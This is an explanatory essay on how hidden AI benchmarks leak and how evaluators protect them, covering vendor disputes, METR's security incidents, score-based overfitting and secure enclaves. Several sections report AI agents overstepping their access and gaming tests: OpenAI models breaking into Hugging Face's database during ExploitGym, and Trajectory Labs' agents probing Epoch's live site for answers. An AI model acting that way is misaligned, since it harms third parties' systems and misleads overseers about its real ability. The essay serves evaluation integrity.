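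The dispute is between two vendors, but some of the information probably belongs to the customer. A strategy document about a lab would cover the data it was buying, its planned purchases and its complaints. If Mercor won the account, it would learn most of this legitimately, because the lab would have to explain its needs again. The risk for the lab is that the documents go to a vendor it hasn't chosen, or that they also describe the vendor's other customers. None of the reports mentions test questions or answer keys among the files.

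Mercor denies wanting any of Scale's secrets. Its co-founder Surya Midha said Ling had told the company about "old documents" in a personal drive, which Mercor had never accessed. Ling wrote on social media that he had never used the files and had meant no harm. Mercor offered to have Ling destroy them, but Scale's spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), that this would destroy key evidence. Deleting a leaked file stops it from spreading further but also removes the best evidence of who opened it and when. If a neutral party holds a forensic copy, the original can be deleted without losing that evidence. OpenAI agreed to something similar in the Apple case when it promised to collect images of employees' devices.

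Scale asked for damages, the return of the documents, and an order barring Mercor from using them. As of May 2026, Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) listed no ruling or settlement. The parties may have settled privately, but no court is publicly known to have decided whether Mercor gained anything from the files.

### METR's near-misses

Evaluators have less commercial reason to misuse a lab's secrets than a rival vendor does, but attackers are interested in evaluators too. In August 2026, METR published an account of two security incidents. METR sorts the data it holds into four classes, and the right-hand column below adds what a competing lab could learn from each.

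| Class | Examples | What a rival could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Transcripts and results already online | Nothing new |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models; keys to those models | Details of METR's tests |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models; hidden reasoning; keys to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards | An unreleased model's abilities, or use of the model itself |
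| Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | How and when a competitor will launch |

The last two classes sit behind information barriers, while researchers can work with the first two more freely. This ranking reflects how sensitive the material is to the labs. It is less suited to protecting the tests, because a transcript of a public model attempting a secret task normally contains the task. This may matter little to METR, which eventually publishes much of its own methodology. An evaluator with a permanent held-out set would need to rank such transcripts higher.

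The key stolen in the March incident worked only for public models. A researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. The app, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the credential that lets software use a model), and received it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

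That is nearly $29,000 a day, and METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations use large volumes of model time anyway, its staff were used to odd errors, and nobody was paying a bill that could have looked too high. Theft of a key from the third class would have been far worse, because a competitor could have used it to question an unreleased model for weeks, and the traffic might have passed for testing. The barrier prevented that here, since the researcher had no such key.

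In May the barrier failed in one place, and some third-class output ended up in the database behind METR's exposed query tool. After learning that attackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including the vulnerable tool. A few days later it put the tool back online, still unaware of the bug. The attackers did not return to the tool, and METR paid a bounty to the outside researcher who reported the flaw. METR considers it highly unlikely that the attackers read sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, pick out the right files and download them without triggering an error message.

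This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with before publication. Its security consultant, Calif, validated the findings on the March theft. METR's embarrassing admission that it restored a faulty tool makes the rest more credible. Other testers face similar probing. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents from another firm's evaluation probing Epoch's site in October 2026, without reaching private data.

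After March, METR tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines, required a security review before researchers put apps online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could. It has since hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner, and begun logging more database queries. It also separated its public applications from its internal systems, so a mistake on a public website should no longer expose internal data. That protection still depends on staff putting the right files on the public side, which is where the May mistake occurred.

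## How running a test can give it away

Running a test can give it away even if no hacker gets into the evaluator's systems. A sponsor may have bought the right to see the questions, and the owner of an AI model receives each question that a tester sends to the model. A developer who sees only scores can use them to work out parts of the answer key. Some AI agents have also searched for the answers during a test.

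### Access by contract

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for it and owns them. Epoch AI may test any developer's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors have neither. Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI only the solutions to a set of 50 problems, so that it can run a test whose answers no AI developer has.

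The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into shared online editors. They learned much later who could read their work. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them and never named the company. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. Epoch explained the ownership and access terms only in January 2025, after contributors and outsiders had complained. By then OpenAI had advertised that o3 scored about 25% on the benchmark, where no earlier model had passed 2%, and few readers knew that OpenAI had most of the answers.

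Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. This did not reassure one contributor, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. A written promise would at least have given Epoch something to enforce. The promise also did not cover using the test to choose between models. A lab can run the problems on each experimental version of a model and keep the versions that do well, which steers development towards the benchmark without training on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this as well, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His denial covers more than the promise did, but outsiders cannot check it either.

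The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the 50-problem set an illusion. If Epoch's mathematicians can solve the problems, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians to solve them, or pay the same ones for their solutions. If each problem takes an expert two days at $2,000 a day, all 50 would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Romer compares OpenAI to a rich student who gets the exam questions in advance and can hire help with the answers. OpenAI's competitors can't do the same because Epoch isn't allowed to show them the questions.

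Before Romer wrote, Besiroglu had argued on Epoch's behalf that labs benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, although Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Romer replied that Glazer was reasoning like a scientist, whose career ends if colleagues catch a lie. In a market that one firm may come to dominate, a lie only has to last until that firm's lead is unbeatable. This explains how a firm could gain from lying, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied. It also assumes that customers would have nowhere else to go, but OpenAI still has several close competitors.

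Romer wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%, far below OpenAI's 25%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or used a different selection of problems. Those explanations are plausible, but a contaminated score would also explain the gap, so the test didn't settle the argument.

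Tier 4, a later and harder part of the benchmark, gives better evidence because its terms are stricter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds both questions and solutions for the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems and about 11% of those OpenAI had. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI had. With eight problems the difference could easily be luck, and the withheld problems may happen to be easier, but the result gives no sign of cheating.

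Scores have since risen so far that memorised solutions can't account for all of the gain. The writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, records that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. If this score covers 300 problems, including the 50 whose solutions Epoch kept, it means 282 correct answers. A model that had memorised the other 250 solutions would still have had to solve 32 of the 50, or 64%. This calculation doesn't answer Romer's objection, since OpenAI had the 50 questions and could have bought the answers. But the dispute matters less than it did, because it is hard to tell the best models apart on a benchmark where they score 94%.

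### Questions sent to the model's owner

Most of the leading models run only on their owners' servers, so an evaluator has to send its questions there. Encryption protects a question on the way, but the model needs the plain text to answer it, so the owner's computers hold that text for at least a moment. This weakens even the strict terms of Tier 4, because Epoch sends OpenAI the 20 withheld problems whenever it tests an OpenAI model on them. One of the two GPT-5 Pro runs went through OpenAI's ordinary web app.

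When a tester sends a model a single question, the server log can hold the full text sent, including any standing instructions and attached files, and the model's reply. It normally also records the account, the time, the model version and the length of the exchange. Testing an AI agent exposes much more, because at each step the agent's software sends the model whatever the agent has just read, such as the task's files, error messages and sometimes feedback from the hidden checks. After a few hundred steps, the log contains a fairly complete description of the test.

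Many evaluators send out the answer key as well as the questions. When answers are essays or reports, evaluators often use a second AI model to grade them, and send it the question, the scoring rubric and the answer. An evaluator that used a GPT model to grade answers by Anthropic's Claude would be giving OpenAI the rubric and a sample of a competitor's work.

A model's owner could easily pick out a test from ordinary traffic. It knows which accounts belong to evaluators, and it may have given them free credits, as one developer did for METR. Five hundred difficult questions with identical instructions, arriving within an hour, also don't look like normal use. But the owner sees only its own models' traffic, so if an evaluator tests models from four labs, each lab receives the questions but not the answers from its competitors' models.

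Some evaluators draw a fresh sample of questions for each test, which slows the exposure without stopping it. Suppose that an evaluator has 2,000 questions and picks 500 at random each time it tests one of a lab's models. After a single test, 75% of the questions are still unseen. After four tests, the share that the lab has received is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

A lab that releases four models in a year would then have received about two thirds of the questions by year's end. Testing a model without sending the questions to its owner requires a different design, such as running the test on a protected computer whose contents neither side can read.

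#### What retention promises cover

AI companies make different promises about training on customers' data, storing it and letting staff read it, and a tester needs to check each one. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for businesses using its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, excluded their data from training unless they opted in. OpenAI kept logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could arrange "zero data retention", which kept the content of their requests out of those logs. Conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT could be used for training unless the user had switched this off, so a researcher who pasted secret test questions into a personal account could have contaminated the next model without anyone breaking a rule.

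Courts can override a deletion promise. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until September but exempted business customers with zero data retention, so an evaluator with that arrangement was better protected than one relying on OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit.

Safety tests get less protection from these promises than mathematics tests do. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep material for up to two years if its filters flagged the material as breaking its usage rules. The filters are likely to flag red-team prompts, and the company's safety staff may then read them. The staff would probably fix the weaknesses the prompts reveal, which is good for the public, but they might also add them to the examples that teach a model or a filter what to refuse.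 If the evaluator then reused the prompts, the product would look safer than it is, because it would have been trained to refuse those particular attacks.

A lab that deletes its logs after 30 days could still copy them before then, and an evaluator cannot inspect the servers to check. Nobody has publicly caught a lab extracting a test from its customers' logs. Doing so would breach the lab's terms and require every employee involved to keep quiet, and the gain would be a higher score on one benchmark. Accidental contamination, through flagged prompts or use of the wrong type of account, seems more likely than theft.

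### What repeated scores reveal

A developer can also learn about a hidden test from the scores alone. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports exactly how many answers were right. The developer submits a sheet of answers, then submits it again with only the first answer changed. If the score goes up, the new answer is correct, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for every question, the developer can work out the answer key in 501 submissions without reading the questions.

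Few evaluators would accept 501 submissions, but developers can cause a similar problem by accident during ordinary development. Adaptive overfitting happens when a developer uses scores on a fixed test to decide what to try next, so later versions increasingly fit the peculiarities of that test's items. The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Picking the best of several finished models is the simplest case. Suppose that a developer has 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and each would get 50% of all possible questions of this type right. On a test of 500 questions, luck moves each variant's score up or down. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that movement, is

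√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.24 percentage points.

The highest of 27 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, which makes 2.0 × 2.24 ≈ 4.5 points. The developer submits all 27, publishes the best and reports about 54.5% for a model whose real ability is 50%. It has told no lies and seen no questions. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and halves when the test is four times as long:

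| Variants tested | Average gain by luck, 500 questions | Average gain by luck, 2,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 27 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

These figures are too high for most real cases, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right. If three quarters of the variance in their scores is shared by all 27, picking the best one raises the score by only about 2.2 points on the 500-question test. That could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched competitors.

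Developers who combine their results can do much better than 4.5 points. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that does this with random guesses. The attacker submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets it kept. Each of those sheets scores only slightly above chance, but the vote adds up their small advantages. On a test of 500 questions, 100 random sheets would produce a combined sheet that scores about 60%, though it would do no better than chance on new questions.

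Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a developer can learn from a failed submission. The leaderboard stores the developer's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. An attacker who submits random answer sheets can therefore no longer see which ones did slightly better than chance, and so can't pick them out for the majority vote.

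Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the developer's best submission, even if the developer chooses each submission after seeing the earlier results. The possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions but shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. A margin of five points on the 500-question test would usually hide both the lucky gain from 27 variants and a genuine improvement of three points.

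In the same year Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, for analysts who have one open dataset and a second, hidden one to check their conclusions. When an analyst tests an idea, the procedure compares its performance on the two datasets. If the results are close, it reports the open dataset's figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst has probably overfitted, and the procedure reports the hidden dataset's figure with random noise added. It gives only a limited number of these noisy answers. It also adds random noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't work back to individual records.

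A test of the reusable holdout used 10,000 artificial records with random labels, so no method of prediction could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary hidden dataset to select 500 useful-looking variables got a reported accuracy of more than 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%. But the procedure needs an open dataset of the same kind as the hidden one, and the web text a lab trains its model on is very different from a mathematics exam. An evaluator could create the open dataset by publishing some of its questions, but it would then have to treat those questions as contaminated.

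Real competitions have suffered less from adaptive overfitting than the theory allows. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where thousands of entrants submit predictions and see their scores on part of a hidden test. Kaggle bases the final ranking on another part, on which entrants have had no feedback. The two sets of scores were mostly close, even though many entrants had submitted repeatedly. One likely reason is that the entrants' models made similar mistakes, which reduces the gain from picking the best. But Kaggle limits daily submissions, while a lab with its own copy of a benchmark can run it as often as it likes.

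#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, was the subject of a dispute in 2025. Its visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by a team led by researchers at Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard, found that the operators, LMArena, let some companies test many private variants and choose which score to make public. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much ratings vary by chance, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. They received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

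The team also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, which includes the visitors' questions, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared about 30%. When the team trained a model on questions from the Arena, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies with more models on the leaderboard thus received more practice material through normal participation.

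LMArena replied that it had publicly described its policy on private testing, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it wanted. It also said that a released model's rating rests on new votes, which reduce the effect of any luck from the private phase. This is convincing about luck, since new votes would pull the ratings of two identical copies together. But it doesn't address a variant that wins because visitors like its style, since new visitors will probably like the style too. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules.

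Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, so it had an interest in the result. But that is a weak reason to dismiss the experiment with identical copies, because Cohere was measuring the noise in its own model's rating.

### AI agents that look for the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills made by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, the only customer material they reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and an older, related test, CyberGym, stored in five datasets. A source told Axios that the models had also accessed something linked to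 CyberGym in the account of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider.

Hugging Face's security team detected the activity on its own systems, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's security team separately found unusual activity inside the company, but by the time the two teams spoke, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing what had happened. The week after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed to be after the scorer more than the answer keys.

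A developer has reason to worry whichever motive was stronger. Knowing how a scorer awards marks can help as much as knowing the solutions, since it applies to every task in the test. Other companies also use this benchmark, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.AI, according to Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. If OpenAI trained a later model on records of the July runs without removing the solutions, that model's ExploitGym score would no longer be comparable with theirs. OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

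Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Doan and Anderson that his team had expected models to look for shortcuts when it designed ExploitGym, and had built in a way to detect them. Models had cheated before, but only inside the test environment and with the files they had been given. Such milder attempts are common. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests.

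The agents that probed Epoch's website in October 2026 were part of an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company testing whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them not to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords on the live site and tried more than 200 times to open Epoch's records of FrontierMath tests. Those records, like METR's transcripts, would probably reveal the problems.

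Epoch AI noticed the agents while they were at work and lost no private data. A decoy on its site drew 36,411 requests in three hours. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. They agreed to continue on a local copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. From 26 October Epoch took part in further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access.

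These agents had a goal that they could not reach and orders to keep trying, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in a routine test. It is better evidence of how hard it is to keep agents away from a target once they start looking. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this. If that is right, a successful agent would have sent whatever it read back to Google's servers for the model to process. Google would then have received questions that OpenAI owns and that Epoch is not allowed to show to OpenAI's competitors, although nobody at Google had asked for them.

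## Ways to run a test without handing it over

An evaluator that wants to test a closed model normally has to send its questions to a company that could benefit from keeping them. The simplest defences limit how many questions are sent or rely on the company's promise to delete them. A stronger defence is to run the model where the company cannot observe the test. Until recently, the evaluator had to persuade the company to hand over the model to do this.

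### Rationing the questions

ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests and divides each test according to who may see it. It publishes some tasks for anyone to practise on. It ranks commercial models on a semi-private set, which it sends to the models' owners through their APIs. It uses a fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, to decide a prize competition. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, the two hidden sets had 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage" but acknowledges some risk for the semi-private one, because commercial APIs had already received it.

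ARC-AGI-3, the current version, tests models on unfamiliar games. If an outside team claims an exceptional score on the public games, ARC Prize may run the team's system on the semi-private ones. It accepts the result only if the two scores are within 15 percentage points of each other. The margin for ARC-AGI-2 is only 3 points because its two sets are about equally hard, whereas ARC-AGI-3's public games are harder than its semi-private ones. The rule catches a team that has tuned its system to the public tasks, but it is a weak defence against a partial leak of the semi-private ones. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, a leak of a quarter of the tasks adds about 14 points, which could fall within the 15-point margin.

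Scale AI, the data vendor, launched its private SEAL leaderboards in 2024 with a rule that a model could appear only the first time its developer encountered the questions. This excludes scores from models whose developers could have trained on the questions, but it doesn't keep the questions secret, so each developer's next model needs new ones.

Suppose an evaluator divides 2,000 questions into four blocks of 500. It can test every lab's first model on the same block, because each lab sees only its own logs, and use a new block for each later model. The blocks run out when a lab releases a fifth model. With the random draws described earlier, even a lab's second model could be tested on questions the lab had already received.

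Testing each model on a different block of questions makes comparisons between one lab's successive models less precise. Luck typically moves a score on 500 questions by 2.2 points, but it moves the gap between two models tested on different blocks by about 3.2 points (2.24 × √2), so a real improvement of three points could easily be missed. The rule is also hard to enforce, since a developer may already have received the questions if their author used its chatbot to polish the wording.

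Scale's work for the US government depends on the same idea. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses, which Scale built with the government's AI testing centre. Scale's head of policy said the key was that no model had seen the questions before. But Scale has now run roughly 30 leading models on them. Unless it made special arrangements, the owners of the closed models have received the questions, which will no longer be new to their next models.

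A test owner can also hand over every question and keep the answers, as Epoch AI does with OpenAI for 50 FrontierMath problems. Epoch scores the model's answers itself, at no extra cost. This protects a test only if its answers are hard to work out. It would be useless for ARC-AGI, because ordinary people can solve the tasks and a few of the lab's employees could write the answer key. It works better for arbitrary scoring rules, such as the vocal ranges in the Terminal-Bench chorale, which no expert could work out from the question. In that case, the evaluator has to run the checks on its own machines and never send their error messages back to the model.

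### Promises to delete

ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests. It says the semi-private tasks may still leak slowly, which is one reason it releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also turns off web search during testing, because a search query could expose a task on the open web.

Such agreements are better than none. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Simone Balloccu and colleagues, which found that 42% of the research papers it covered might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers had used versions of the models whose terms let OpenAI train on conversations. The survey put the total at about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. Those researchers weren't trying to keep the data secret and had no contract, and an agreement would have prevented this kind of leak.

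Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long protected outside testers' prompts with contracts and a rule against logging them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that these protections can still fail by accident. Both groups include Google staff, and Google's cloud business sells the alternative they propose. Their argument is still sound, because an agreement not to keep logs doesn't help if an engineer copies a batch of requests while fixing a fault.

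### Running the model on the evaluator's machines

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), an evaluator can download them and run the test on its own computers. The developer then learns only what the evaluator chooses to publish. The evaluator has to pay for the hardware, and everyone else has to trust it to run the model correctly. A wrong setting could lower the score, and the developer couldn't find the mistake without seeing the questions.

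Closed labs refuse to give outside evaluators their models' weights because the weights are their most valuable secret. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Some testers get direct access for other work, such as examining a model's internal activity, but they tend to work at the lab or have close ties to it.

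Governments may have more leverage. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the US testing centre has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments. Testing there would limit who at the lab could see the questions, though how much depends on who operates the machines and who can read their logs.

ARC Prize asks outside teams for their code instead of their answers. Its staff check the code for anything that records the tasks or contacts an unknown service, then replace the public tasks in the team's notebook with semi-private ones and run it. The run must take less than 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. The team never receives the semi-private tasks, but it has to publish its whole solution, which a leading lab would not do. Many entries also call commercial models, so some tasks still reach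 those models' owners.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets an evaluator test a lab's model on one machine without the lab seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

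Encryption alone doesn't protect the questions, because a program inside the enclave could copy them out. Each side therefore needs proof, called attestation, of which code is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software does. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that its manufacturer built in, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

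Each side then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can compute the expected hashes by building the same software from public source code, or rely on someone else who has. Each side sends the chip a random number to include in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the hashes and the random number match, it sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

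Trask and colleagues run a test this way with PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined. One side launches and pays for the enclave, which lets that side switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Each side checks the attestation, uploads its material and approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved, then releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

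Each side may want to hide some of its code because the code may contain trade secrets. A lab's software for running a model, for example, can reveal how the model is built. PySyft lets each side black out part of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden part calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

#### The 2026 pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first two tests of this kind on a closed commercial model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.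 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's replies, and the testers could not see the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, using only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

An operator can normally defeat an enclave only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilots, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the testers needed protection from the company running the machine. The memory encryption should have protected against Google as well as anyone else, but other parts of the proof depended on Google. Its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google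 judged it too much work to rewrite Gemini's software using only open-source parts, so the testers couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this last problem, and AVERI went ahead.

Trask and colleagues disclose all of these weaknesses. The pilots protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API would have, but their phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for a test that relied on Google's honesty at several points. Running the same software on a competitor's cloud would reduce that reliance, though Google might not want its weights there.

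The chips have flaws too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Since the attestation report identifies the software and its version, each side can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes. Running a test on several makers' chips would make the result harder to fake but the questions easier to steal, because breaking any one chip would expose them.

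Schnabl and colleagues also use enclaves to tie a score to a particular model. Their enclave publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, they can check that its hash matches the record. This check would have exposed the difference between the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena and the one it released. It works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test in an enclave.

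#### What enclaves cost

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the loss on the type of Google Cloud machine used in the pilot with AVERI. With the protection on, a small model processed about 15% less text per second and a larger one about 17.5% less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of under 10% on a similar chip that Microsoft rents out, and the loss shrank as the chip handled more text at once.

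*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of the variation. A protected chip calculates at nearly full speed, but protection adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction sent by the main processor. On the newer chips tested, software that sends instructions one at a time lost 30 to 40% of its speed, while software that bundled them lost only 1 to 3%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. But even a 40% loss would be tolerable for testing, since a ten-hour test would take about 17 hours.

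Costs have fallen a lot since Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. They also had to compress the model to fit, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an auditor would have been testing a noticeably worse model than the one on sale.

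Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many machines. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across eight chips in one computer, with encrypted links between them, and lost only about 3% of performance. They did not measure connections between computers. Trask and colleagues leave that for future work, and say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review rather than computing speed.

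Medical AI testing has the same problem. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests models on patient records inside an enclave, so hospitals don't reveal the records and developers don't reveal their code. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

Full secrecy can make safety faults harder to fix. If Gemini gave dangerous instructions during one of the pilots, Google couldn't see the prompt or the reply, so the company couldn't fix the fault unless the testers reported it.

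### Computing on encrypted questions

Encryption can protect the questions without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts a question, the lab runs its model on the encrypted text, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answer. The weights never leave the lab, and the lab learns little beyond the question's approximate length and when it arrived.

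The computation is very slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model, took 94.5 seconds to read an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, on one NVIDIA H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. At that rate, eight chips would need about three and a half hours to read 500 short questions and produce only the first token of each answer. Each further token needs another pass through the model. The leading models are many times larger, so nobody could run a serious test of one this way today. The method is more practical for small models that sort text into categories, such as BERT-Base, which took 4.94 seconds on eight chips.

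Another method, secure multi-party computation, splits the work between the two sides' computers, which exchange random-looking messages and reveal only the final result. Rajore and colleagues compared it with an enclave in 2024. Llama-2-7B took 0.0530 seconds per question on an ordinary machine, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation. The full test of 5,153 questions would have taken less than five minutes without protection and more than 17 hours with multi-party computation. The two computers exchanged about 39 gigabytes per question, so the full test would have moved about 199 terabytes.

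The split computation also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many labs keep secret. The version that Rajore and colleagues tested assumes that both sides follow the procedure honestly. Encrypting the questions doesn't by itself prove which model answered them, so a lab could still run a better model than the one it sells.

The table compares the designs for a lab that keeps its model's weights secret.

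| Design | Where the model runs | What the lab receives | What the evaluator receives | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private set with a no-retention agreement | Lab's servers | Questions | Answers | Negotiating the agreement | Nobody can check that the lab deleted the questions |
| Private set, run on submitted code | Evaluator's account | Score | Answers and full code | Staff time | Labs won't share their code |
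| First contact only | Lab's servers | Questions, once | Answers | New questions for each model | The lab may have seen them earlier |
| Solutions withheld | Lab's servers | Questions | Answers | Almost nothing | The lab can pay someone to solve them |
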